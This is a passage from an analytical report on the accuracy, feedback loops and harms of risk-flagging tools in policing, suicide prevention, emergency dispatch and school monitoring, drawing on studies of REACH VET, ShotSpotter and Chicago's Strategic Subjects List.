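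The weakest assumption is that policing adds markers only to harmless people. Officers who patrol an area heavily will probably arrest more of its violent residents too. Pollanen tries a version in which violent people in the heavily policed group have each marker 75% of the time instead of 68%, and the gap shrinks only to about fivefold. But that version raises the marker rate for violent people by a tenth, while the rate for harmless people still more than doubles. A larger rise would help more, but even if the tool caught every violent person in that group at this cut-off, its precision there would be only about 17%. A higher cut-off for the group would reduce its false alarms but miss more of its violent members.

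Pollanen also checks the theorem against the COMPAS data from Broward County. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants on average, but their false positive rate was 2.9 times as high (14.2% compared with 4.9%). The theorem predicts this kind of disproportionate rise, but the data can't show that policing caused it. The theorem also describes only a single moment. It is reasonable to conjecture that the gap widens as police act on the flags, but Pollanen leaves that question to future work.

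### Nobody checks the unflagged cases

A system can learn only from outcomes that somebody records. If police prevent violence after a correct flag, the flag looks like a false alarm. Few people follow up unflagged cases, and a threat among them that never comes to light goes into the records as harmless.

Suppose a school's software scans 10,000 messages, of which 20 are real threats. It flags 200 messages, including 10 of the threats, and staff confirm those 10. Staff learn of two other threats because a friend tells a teacher. The records now show 12 threats, 10 of which the software flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 83% when it is 50%. If developers retrain the software on these records, they will give it eight real threats as examples of harmless messages.

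Leaving out the unchecked messages doesn't solve the problem. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that retraining only on checked cases can take a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow. Applied to threats, their example assumes that every case is dangerous, but only 10% show a certain sign and staff check only those. A simple model learns from the checked cases that the sign means danger, relies on it as heavily as it can, and rates the other 90% as safe. With data on every case, it would have learned to ignore the sign.

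Selective checking can also cause false alarms. When a patient's heart trace is normal, doctors may order a definitive test only if something else worries them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that normal traces can then appear riskier among tested patients, although this pattern doesn't hold among untested ones. Similarly, a school that investigates bland messages only when a friend has raised concerns could train its software to treat bland messages as dangerous.

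Checking a random sample of unflagged cases would correct the bias in principle, but threats are so rare that the sample would have to be very large. In the hypothetical million-case system, the middle threshold leaves five threats among almost 990,000 unflagged cases, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. An agency would usually learn more by checking cases just below the threshold.

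Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for cardiac arrest patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It evaluates those cases separately because the experts are guessing. Valdrighi and colleagues instead train the model against the worst plausible outcomes for the unchecked cases. In a lending simulation, this worked almost as well as knowing every outcome.

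It is mathematically certain that selective checking can distort a model's predictions. The size of the distortion in the tools that police and schools use is much less certain, because measuring it requires outcomes that nobody recorded.

### Chicago's list of likely victims

In March 2013, Chicago police put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List because a model and police intelligence suggested they were at high risk of gun violence. The model estimated each person's risk of being murdered by counting how often police had arrested them alongside someone who was later killed, or alongside an associate of such a person. District commanders received little guidance, and most told their officers to contact the people listed.

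*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Over the following year, those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. They had more recorded contact with police and were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

That ratio is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group. It was the only significant result among the five outcomes tested, so chance may explain some of it. Police had not chosen people for the list at random, so unmeasured differences between the groups may also explain some of it.

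Chicago police offered another explanation, that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. At least one of the nine arrests is consistent with this, because it was for a shooting that happened before the list came into use. If so, officers were looking for suspects with a model that predicted victims.

If so, a person on the list who fires a gun is more likely to be caught than someone else who does the same, and testing the model by counting arrests will overstate its accuracy. The model's developers later said that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that figure includes arrests, the way police used the list could account for part of it.

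Saunders and colleagues think the list may have helped police identify people who had committed shootings. But it hardly worked as a warning system for victims, since only three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago over the following year were on it.

### Do thresholds drift?

The threshold may also be part of a feedback loop. Suppose an agency lowers it after a widely reported attack. False alarms increase but attract little attention, so the agency faces less pressure to raise it again. Staff eventually tire of the alarms, and the agency quietly cancels its contract for the system and no longer receives any alerts.

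This account is conjecture, and the known cases fit it only partly. OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring users to the police, which resembles the first step, but it may have begun changing them before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Philadelphia's probation department instead flagged fewer people because it lacked the staff to supervise more.

The best-known cancellations were public, and false alarms were not the main complaint. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020 after years of criticism over racial bias and civil liberties. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland followed in January 2021. Criminal Legal News reports that police in Elgin, Illinois, also stopped using PredPol, which a deputy chief called "bias-by-proxy". Quiet cancellations may also be common, but outsiders seldom hear about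 them.

The effective threshold can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If a retrained model gives higher scores overall, a fixed cut-off of 0.8 will flag more cases than before. An agency that logged every retraining and threshold change, with the reasons, could tell whether a rise in flagged cases came from retraining or from a threshold changed in response to bad publicity.

### Hiding from the system

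People may also change what they write or do because they know they are being monitored. Researchers use the term strategic classification for cases where people change a model's inputs without changing the outcome it is meant to predict. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of loan applicants who change their details to win approval but are no more likely to repay. Someone planning an attack could similarly avoid obvious words, open a new account or switch to an app that nobody monitors. Dangerous people have an obvious reason to do this, but how many do is a matter of conjecture.

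Harmless people have less reason to hide, so hiding would probably reduce sensitivity more than false alarms. Suppose 40% of the threats that the middle threshold would catch came from people who managed to hide. The system would catch 57 threats instead of 95 and still raise 9,999 false alarms. Managers who saw fewer confirmed threats might conclude that monitoring had deterred people.

Extra patrols sometimes deter crime. In Jabri's study, serious crime fell where the patrols went, and there was no sign that it had moved to neighbouring areas. To tell whether violence has been deterred or only hidden, an agency needs a measure that doesn't depend on its own alerts or arrests, such as the number of people hospitals treat for assault injuries.

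## Triage of suicide risk and emergency calls

Death certificates record suicides whether or not software flagged the person, which gives suicide prevention a measure that doesn't depend on its own alerts. Far more people are at some risk than clinicians can contact, so health services mostly use risk scores for triage, ranking people by urgency when help is scarce.

Unlike an alarm, which compares each case with a threshold, triage compares people with one another. Suppose a clinic has enough staff to phone 20 patients a day and calls those with the highest scores. On Monday the 20th patient has a 6% risk of attempting suicide. On Thursday, a quieter day, the 20th has a 2% risk. The threshold for a call has fallen from 6% to 2%, so a patient with a 4% risk gets a call on Thursday but not on Monday, although nobody has changed their view of how bad a miss is.

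The harm of a missed case relative to that of a false alarm still matters. If a call is worthwhile when a patient's risk is above 1%, the clinic should also have phoned everyone between 1% and 6% on Monday, and the number it couldn't phone measures its staff shortage. If the 20th patient's risk ever fell below 1%, staff should stop before the end of the list. A false alarm also does more harm when help is scarce, because it takes a call away from the patient ranked 21st.

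Ranking people by risk differs from ranking them by how much they would benefit from help. The patient at highest risk may already see a psychiatrist every week, and a call could do more for someone lower on the list who sees no clinician.

### Over-triage and under-triage

Over-triage is a false alarm that gives someone a more urgent response than they need, and under-triage is a missed escalation that gives them a less urgent one.

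US trauma care openly tolerates far more false alarms than misses. Ambulance crews have to decide which injured people to take to a major trauma centre and which to an ordinary hospital. The American College of Surgeons has long aimed to keep under-triage at or below 5% of severely injured patients, while accepting over-triage of about 25% to 35%. Trauma systems calculate these percentages in different ways. If over-triage means the share of trauma centre patients who didn't need to be there, a system at both upper limits sends 35 people unnecessarily for every 65 it sends correctly, and misses between three and four, which is about ten false alarms per miss.

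The standard is possible because an unnecessary trip to a trauma centre seldom injures anyone. It mainly ties up a bed and a surgical team that another patient may need, so the tolerable amount of over-triage depends on how full the centre is.

### How well models predict suicide

Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 models in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019). Most had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but most also had a precision of 1% or less, according to *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*. SMI Adviser concludes that the models are not useful on their own.

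False alarms and missed cases in suicide prediction predate machine learning. In a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny, 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false alarms, and more than half of the suicides occurred among people rated low-risk. In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) say that every later study of this kind found much the same. They argue that services should stop using risk assessment to decide who gets help and should instead try to give every patient adequate care.

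Even at such low precision, a cheap response can be worthwhile. In 2021, Ross and colleagues calculated how precise a model would have to be for US primary care to get value for money from acting on its flags. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* gives their results for a model that wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases:

| Response | Precision needed, suicide attempts | Precision needed, suicide deaths |
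|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and phone calls | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% |

A safety plan is a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Making the plan and the calls would be worth the money at a precision of 0.8%, meaning that 124 of every 125 people flagged would never have attempted suicide. Therapy would need about two to three times that precision because it uses more resources.

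Some models exceed these figures. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes one that scored visits to mental health clinics. After visits with the top 5% of risk scores, 5.4% of patients attempted suicide and 0.26% died by suicide within 90 days. Of all the suicide deaths, 48% followed those visits. The comparison is rough because mental health patients are at higher risk than the primary care patients in Ross's calculation. Still, this level of precision could justify a phone call and perhaps therapy.

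More complex software has added little. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compared a simple model with a combination of three models that used more detail about the timing of events. When each flagged the 1% of mental health visits with the highest predicted risk, the simple model caught 16.0% of suicide attempts with a precision of 10.4%, and the combination caught 18.2% with a precision of 11.1%.

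Researchers still disagree about what to do with such results. Scimex (2025) reports that Matthew Spittal and colleagues analysed 53 machine learning studies and concluded that the algorithms were too inaccurate for screening or for deciding whom to help first. According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using risk assessments to predict suicide. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* defends the models, partly on economic grounds. It cites an analysis of OxMIS, a tool for people with severe mental illness, which found that treating a risk above 1% as high could save money in England and slightly improve health.

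The disagreement depends largely on what happens to people with low scores. If the model only decides who gets an extra phone call, most people it misses still get the care they would have had anyway, but the same misses become dangerous if a clinic uses low scores to turn people away.

### The US veterans' programme

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has run the best-studied programme, REACH VET, since 2017. Each month a model with 61 inputs scores every patient's suicide risk. The programme flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each of 141 facilities, so a patient flagged at one facility might not be flagged at another where more patients have high scores. A coordinator tells each flagged patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and contacts them.

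*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) recreated the model's scores for five months of 2018 and checked what happened in the 30 days after each. In an average month, about 6.3 million patients had scores, and 6,276 were in the top 0.1%. Of the 179 patients who died by suicide, 3.4 were in that group. Precision was 0.054%, and the model missed 98.1% of the deaths.

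The size of the list explains part of this. Even a perfect model that put all 179 people on it would have a precision of under 3%, because the list has more than 6,000 places. Flagging the top 5% would identify more of the people who die, but staff would have to review about 314,000 patients each month.

The results also depend on what counts as a correct flag. When Harris and colleagues counted suicide attempts as well as deaths, precision rose almost a hundredfold, to 5.2%, and the share of cases missed fell to 85.5%. A longer follow-up has a similar effect. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* that 0.28% of patients entering the top group died by suicide within six months.

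To find out whether the programme helps, McCarthy and colleagues compared patients in the top group with patients just below the cut-off. They also ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme began, to identify equivalent groups in those years. They needed these comparisons because people tend to enter the top group at a bad time, and many would improve anyway. The table shows how the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt changed from the six months before they entered the group to the six months after.

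| | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme existed | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| With the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

Most of the 10-point fall would probably have happened without the programme, which accounts for about 2 points. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points, a surprisingly large change for such a simple adjustment. The groups' trends had also differed slightly before the programme. The programme probably reduced recorded attempts, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Flagged patients also completed more appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan.

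A shorter study found no sign of fewer deaths, and a longer one reached the same result. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed patients for up to two years. They estimated 8% fewer suicides at two years, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% fewer to 24% more. They calculate that detecting a 10% reduction over one year would take about 1.4 million patients. The programme may therefore save some of the people it flags, but it cannot do much about the national total, because preventing every suicide in the flagged group in the month after scoring would have prevented about 2% of suicides among all patients.

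Poor follow-through probably doesn't explain the lack of an effect on deaths, at least in later years. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that staff tried to contact 43% of flagged patients in March 2017 and 99% in September 2021. By then, 89% of the attempts reached the patient. He also reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had answered no to a questionnaire item about suicidal thoughts. A clinic that relied on that item instead of the model would still miss most of the people who die by suicide.

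The department replaced the model in June 2025. The new version, REACH VET 2.0, uses 650 predictors and identifies more cases, according to ORNL's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. It also includes military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, two risk factors for women veterans that the first model left out (*Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*, 2025). The omission could have lowered women's rankings even if the model worked well on average, since more than nine in ten of the patients McCarthy and colleagues studied were men. A better ranking will put more of the right people on the list, but it doesn't show whether outreach then prevents deaths.

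A randomised trial would give more convincing evidence than comparisons between years. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes such a trial in three large US health systems, where clinics begin using a suicide risk model at different, randomly chosen times.

### Getting a clinician to respond

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee that compared two ways of alerting clinicians to suicide risk. A model estimated each neurology patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. The estimated risk was 2% or more in 596 of 7,732 visits. In a random half of these, a pop-up interrupted the clinician's work. In the others, a line reading "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel.

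Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the side panel. They recorded an assessment in 22% of pop-up visits and 4% of side-panel visits, compared with 8% of visits in the same clinics a year earlier. The side panel had almost no effect, although the same model generated both alerts. But a hospital that added a pop-up for every risk would make alarm fatigue more likely.

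The trial compared how often clinicians asked about suicide, and was far too small to show whether asking prevented any suicides. It recorded no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group during the following 30 days, although the average predicted risk of just over 3% implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Screening can't explain the difference, since most patients weren't screened. The trial may have missed some attempts, for instance because another hospital treated the patient. If it didn't, the scores were much too high for these clinics, and the 2% threshold flagged people whose risk was far below 2%.

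*Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* names two influences on clinicians' workload besides the alert threshold: how a clinic handles repeated alerts about one patient, and how many alerts concern people whose clinicians already know about the risk. An alert about a known risk may be correct but change nothing.

### Ordering a crisis-line queue

People who contact a crisis service often say directly that they are in danger, so software can detect stated risk and less often has to predict unstated risk. Crisis Text Line, a US service, uses machine learning to move texters who seem to be at imminent risk to the front of the queue.

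In 2023, Akshay Swaminathan and colleagues reported on a filter they built for a US telehealth company that was receiving patients' messages faster than staff could read them. The filter looked for keywords and then scored the message with a simple statistical model. In a month with 102,471 messages, it caught 98% of those that staff considered a possible crisis, and 66% of its flags were correct. The typical wait before a specialist saw a crisis message fell from about nine hours to around ten minutes. The study did not show how many people this saved, but nine hours is too long a wait for someone who has written that they are about to kill themselves.

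Moving some people up a queue makes others wait longer. If a service answers one person a minute and moves ten people to the front, someone whom the software wrongly ranks 11th can wait up to ten minutes longer. People who describe their distress indirectly, or in a language the software handles badly, are the most likely to be ranked too low. A service can limit the harm by setting a maximum wait for everyone, regardless of score.

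Language models might understand indirect messages better than keyword filters do. In a 2025 study by Ryan McBain and colleagues, clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, and the researchers put each question to three chatbots 100 times. The chatbots' willingness to answer matched the clinicians' judgement at the highest and lowest levels of risk but did not reliably distinguish the levels in between. The study tested only which questions the chatbots would answer, and newer models may do better. A crisis service would still need to test a model on intermediate-risk cases from its own queue, because counsellors can usually recognise the highest and lowest risks without help.

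### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise it and talk the caller through chest compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that monitored calls in Copenhagen and updated its estimate of a cardiac arrest every second. It processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 about confirmed cardiac arrests.

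| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Whenever the software suspected a cardiac arrest, randomisation determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Among the 654 confirmed arrests in the final analysis, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease in recognition to an increase of about seven percentage points. Dispatchers did not recognise arrests any faster with the alert either.

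One reason is that the software and the dispatchers mostly recognised the same calls. The trial included only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers caught nine in ten of those without help. Even a perfect response to the alerts would have raised recognition by only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the researchers had planned the trial to detect. A buyer can learn very little about how much the two will achieve together by comparing the software's 85% with the dispatchers' 77.5%.

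Dispatchers also had reasons to doubt the alerts. More than four in five were false, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool gave no explanation for them. While talking to the caller, a dispatcher had to decide whether to trust the alert over what they had just heard. In 22 cases, dispatchers saw a correct alert and still didn't recognise the arrest. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have trained the dispatchers more. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on calls without them, which would hide some of the tool's benefit.

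Training dispatchers to obey every alert would have led them to recognise 54 more cardiac arrests and send 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That would be a 2.7% increase in urgent dispatches, which a city with spare ambulances could accept. But recognising an arrest often doesn't save the patient. If it saved one in 20 of those 54 people, the city would send about 560 extra ambulances for each life saved, and some of those ambulances might be needed elsewhere. Obeying the alerts would also have brought faster help in the arrests that dispatchers already recognised, because the alerts identified those arrests about 20 seconds earlier.

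A bigger limitation was that the software's servers were too small, so it missed a quarter of all calls. A system that catches 85% of cardiac arrests in three-quarters of the calls catches about 64% overall.

### When the response is forced admission

An unneeded phone call may worry or annoy someone, but an unneeded stay on a locked ward can make them lose a job or a home. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied the effects of such stays in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Emergency doctors, not AI, made the decisions in the study. Doctors there can hold a person for up to five days if mental illness makes that person a danger to themselves or others, and a court can extend the stay.

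The study compares patients who happened to get stricter doctors with those who got more lenient ones. Comparing admitted patients with those sent home would be misleading, because doctors try to admit those in most danger. Whichever doctor is free takes the next urgent patient. Doctors near the lenient end admitted about 64% of the people they evaluated, and those near the strict end about 93%. Patients who arrived at the same hospital during similar shifts therefore had different chances of admission for reasons unrelated to their condition. If those with stricter doctors did worse, admission was probably the cause.

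The data covered 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 from 2014 to 2023. The method measures the effect of admission only on people whom some doctors would admit and others would not, about 43% of the total. In the three months after evaluation, admission raised these patients' chance of dying by suicide or overdose from 1.1% to 2.1%, and their chance of being charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%.

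Disruption may explain part of this. Earnings fell by about 19% in the quarter after the evaluation, and more people who had not recently used a homeless shelter began using one. Admission didn't measurably increase later use of outpatient care.

In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, the commentator deBoer doubts both assumptions behind the study's method, that patients get doctors at random and that doctors affect outcomes only by deciding on admission. The first is well supported, because patients' recorded characteristics did not predict how readily their doctor admitted people. The second is harder to check. A doctor who seldom admits people might also be better at calming them or arranging help at home, and this difference in skill would then look like harm from admission. Different doctors treated the patients on the ward, which rules out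 differences in the first doctor's ward care but not in these other skills.

Even if the estimates are right, they don't show that forced admission is harmful in general. They leave out the people whom every doctor would admit, who may be the most likely to benefit. Allegheny County also admits 78% of those evaluated, an unusually large share, so its borderline cases may be milder than those in a place that admits fewer. The results also don't isolate false alarms, because some of the borderline patients were in danger.

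The study is still relevant to AI triage, because lowering a threshold adds borderline cases first. If software persuaded doctors in Allegheny County to admit more borderline patients, the best available estimate is that more of those patients would die. Under the cost rule for imperfect responses, no probability of danger justifies a response that makes real cases worse. But software might flag different people from the ones doctors disagree about, so a hospital would have to measure the effect on its own patients. Until it has, a high score is a much better reason to talk to someone than to hospitalize them involuntarily.

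## Evidence of harm from false alarms in policing and schools

A false alarm about suicide can lead to an unnecessary stay on a locked ward. A false alarm about a gun or a threat usually brings police officers or a summons to the principal's office, and the harm can be direct, displaced or diffuse.

False alarms can directly harm the person flagged or anyone nearby when officers arrive. The harms include stops, searches, arrests, injuries and lasting fear. At Kenwood High School, for example, police handcuffed four students. Researchers can count stops and arrests if police records show which alert led to them, but they have to ask people about fear.

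While officers check an alert, people elsewhere who need them may wait longer. Researchers can measure this displaced harm by comparing response times to other emergencies in places with and without the alert system.

Some harm from false alarms spreads through a whole neighbourhood or school. Residents may trust the police less, and students may stop writing about how they feel. Surveys can measure some of these effects, but a student's decision not to write something leaves no record.

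The best evidence on direct and displaced harm comes from gunshot detection, because cities have used it for years and police record each alert.

### From a bang to a patrol car

The company reviewer who listens to each ShotSpotter recording also looks at the shape of the sound wave and checks how many sensors picked it up. In New York in June 2023, police received alerts an average of 43 seconds after the sound, according to the New York City Comptroller.

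In Chicago, an analyst at a police district centre passed each alert to 911 emergency dispatchers, who gave it the same priority as a call about an immediate threat to life. Officers had to search within 25 metres of the alert's location for victims, witnesses and evidence such as shell casings.

### What officers found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined all 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers reported evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1% of all responses, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. The most common outcome, recorded in 29,480 cases, was the catch-all code "other police service".

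The reviewers also matched alerts to the reports officers must write when they stop someone. They found at least one stop for 1,056 alerts (2.1%), and these stops involved 1,740 people. The table shows how many of those alerts led to each result at least once.

| Result | Alerts | Share of alerts with a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pat-down | 825 | 78% |
| Search | 342 | 32% |
| Arrest | 244 | 23% |
| Gun recovered | 152 | 14% |

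For every alert that led officers to a gun, more than five led them to pat someone down. Some of the people they stopped may have been near a real shooting, so these figures don't measure harm from false alarms alone. The figures also suggest that most alerts ended with officers looking around and leaving, unless many stops went unrecorded.

Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match an alert. The reviewers read 72 of them and found ten in which officers relied on how often alerts occurred in the area. In one case, a man had sworn at officers and had something heavy in his pocket. The officers cited the many nearby alerts as a reason to suspect a gun, patted him down and found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest. A false alert can therefore affect someone who walks down the same street weeks later, and the extra stops can feed back into police data.

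New York police confirmed 8% to 20% of alerts as shootings in the months the auditors sampled. Officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each alert they couldn't confirm and 20 minutes on each one they judged unfounded. In June 2023, these two kinds of alerts took up 427 hours of police time, counting only one officer per alert.

PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* reports that a ShotSpotter alert led to the fatal police shooting of a 13-year-old boy in March 2021. But prosecutors said a man with the boy had just fired a gun, so the death is evidence of the danger of an armed response rather than of harm from a false alarm.

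### Why an unconfirmed alert may be real

Officers may find no evidence of a real gunshot. The shooter may drive away, a revolver doesn't eject its casings when fired, and a casing in long grass is easy to miss at night. If nobody is hurt and nobody wants to talk to the police, officers will record the alert as unconfirmed.

Unreported gunfire seems to be common. In Washington, DC, sensors covering only part of the city recorded 6,668 gunshot events in 2011, while police recorded 577 assaults with firearms in the whole city (*Is Gun Violence Contagious?* (2016)). A large gap is expected because many shots hit nobody and are not aimed at anyone. A Brookings study cited by the Chicago inspector general found that only 12.4% of shooting incidents in Washington led to a 911 call.

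That percentage can't show that ShotSpotter's alerts are accurate, because the study assumed they were when it used them to count shootings. If some of the alerts were for fireworks, nobody would have phoned to report a shooting, and the study would have counted them as unreported gunfire.

Comparing sensor alerts with 911 calls about gunfire is fairer, since officers can miss shell casings after either one. In Kansas City, police were 15% more likely to classify alerts as unfounded than they were calls, according to the National Institute of Justice. In Chicago, about 2.2% of alerts led to an arrest, compared with 3.5% of gun-related calls before the sensors arrived. Calls did better in both cities, but the gaps are far too small to suggest that nine alerts in ten are false. A caller can also tell officers where to look or describe the shooter, which makes a real shooting easier to confirm.

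SoundThinking, the vendor, makes a similar defence in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, which argues that the inspector general audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked, and relied on incomplete data. The company also told Smart Cities Dive that New York's auditors had focused on the wrong metrics. The company is right that missing evidence doesn't prove a false alarm, but it mistakenly treats missing evidence as proof of success when it advertises 97% accuracy.

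Uncertainty about whether a bang was a firework or a gun matters less to someone deciding whether to send officers, because if officers spend half an hour finding nothing, that time is lost either way.

### Slower help for other callers

Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, measured how that lost time affected other people in Chicago. The city installed sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts, one after another, in 2017 and 2018. The two economists compared the change in response times to urgent 911 calls in districts that had just received sensors with the change in districts that had none. They excluded the sensor alerts themselves.

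For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer (about one minute) to send an officer after the sensors arrived, and officers reached the scene 13% later (a little under two minutes). The chance of an arrest fell by 9%. Since only about 3% of urgent calls ended in an arrest, that is roughly one fewer arrest for every 400 calls.

The pattern of delays is consistent with officers being busy with alerts. Chicago police went to about 70 alerts a day, which took roughly 75 officer-hours. In their 2024 draft, Topper and Ferrazares report that arrival times hardly changed during the day shift, when there were few alerts. Arrivals were 17% later on days when a district had fewer officers than usual and 8% later on better-staffed days. Each extra alert in a district added about eight seconds to the average arrival time there that day.

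The study is missing about 45% of arrival times, probably because officers forgot to report them, although its dispatch times are complete. Chicago also introduced body cameras and new police analysis centres at around the same time, but accounting for these made little difference. When the researchers left out the districts that never got sensors, the estimates still pointed to delays but were too imprecise to be conclusive. Despite these weaknesses, the main result is the strongest evidence of harm in this field, because it rests on millions of calls and a reasonable comparison.

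The measured delay comes from all alerts, however, including those for real shootings, which also keep officers busy. A district with sensors had about six alerts on an average day. If half were false, eliminating them would shorten other callers' waits by about 24 seconds on average. The rest of the delay would come from responding to real gunfire.

Police also took about a minute longer to reach calls that involved emergency medical services. A delay like this matters most when someone is badly hurt, and Chicago ambulance crews have to wait for police if a scene may be unsafe. Nobody has shown that patients died because of the delay.

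### Do the sensors help?

The sensors do alert police to shootings that nobody reports. Of the 122 shootings that New York police confirmed after alerts in June 2023, 33 had no matching 911 call. Officers spent 427 hours on alerts they couldn't confirm, or about 13 hours for each of those 33 shootings. That could be a good use of time if one of the 33 alerts led police to a wounded person, but the audit doesn't give the number of wounded.

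Police may also arrive sooner. In New York, they reached the scene 98 seconds faster for alerts than for 911 calls about outdoor gunfire. The police had published a gap of about five minutes, but that figure compared alerts with a mix of emergencies that included burglaries. The police reply that the real gap is longer than 98 seconds because callers may hesitate before phoning. This is plausible, but nobody knows how long callers wait.

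According to a police report that South Side Weekly obtained, Chicago officers reached alerts more than two minutes sooner. The report used arrival times that officers had logged themselves. Researchers at Northeastern University used the GPS positions of patrol cars instead and found a gain of about ten seconds.

The same research group, led by the criminologist Eric Piza, did find other benefits, as ShotSpotter helped police locate victims and recover evidence (Northeastern University's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter*). The evidence did not lead to more solved cases in Chicago or Kansas City. None of seven earlier evaluations that Piza's team reviewed found an increase in solved cases either (Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*).

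Most studies also find no fall in shootings. Piza's team found no improvement in public safety in either city, and Topper and Ferrazares found no lasting change in the number of gun crime victims. A study of 68 large US counties between 1999 and 2016 found no significant effect on gun homicides. Detroit is a partial exception. In police data from 2017 to 2022, violent crime fell by 6.5% where the city installed sensors, but that result was only weakly significant, and nonviolent crime rose by slightly more.

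The sensors could still save lives without reducing shootings, if officers reached wounded people sooner. To test this, researchers would have to link alerts to hospital records and compare how many gunshot victims survived.

### The argument in 2026

Chicago switched its sensors off in September 2024, which made it possible to test whether police responded faster without them. In May 2026, UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reported that response times to urgent calls had fallen by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that used to have sensors. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had ended the contract, welcomed the analysis, and some council members criticised it (Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026)).

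SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that the analysis had no peer review, no published method and no adjustment for the time of year. These objections are serious, even though the company has an interest in the answer. The improvement is also suspiciously large. Installing the sensors delayed officers by less than two minutes, so removing them should not by itself save more than four minutes, unless the delay had grown a great deal since 2022. An improvement is consistent with Topper and Ferrazares's findings, but other changes probably explain much of it.

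Cities have drawn different conclusions about gunshot detection technology. Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its ShotSpotter contract (WRGA, 2026, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*). Phoenix renewed a $6 million contract in December (Buchanan, 2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*). Chicago is planning a trial and has already changed the plan (CBS News, *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*).

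VerBruggen (2025), in a review for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, calls ShotSpotter a way to improve the response to gunfire "at the margin" and advises understaffed departments to fix their staffing first. The Chicago results support him. Topper and Ferrazares estimate that the city would have needed 36% more officers to offset the delay, and a city that could afford them might prefer to use them elsewhere.

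### Monitoring students' accounts

The evidence on school monitoring is much thinner and consists mostly of individual cases and a few districts' records. For a 2025 investigation, the Associated Press analysed ten months of Gaggle alerts from Lawrence, Kansas. Officials had dismissed almost two-thirds of them, including more than 200 that came from homework.

About one alert in three therefore deserved attention, a far better rate than for most gun-detection systems. But Gaggle also flags things like nudity, so an alert that officials took seriously was not necessarily about danger. The share that concerned a real risk of suicide or violence must be lower than a third, but the Lawrence figures don't show by how much.

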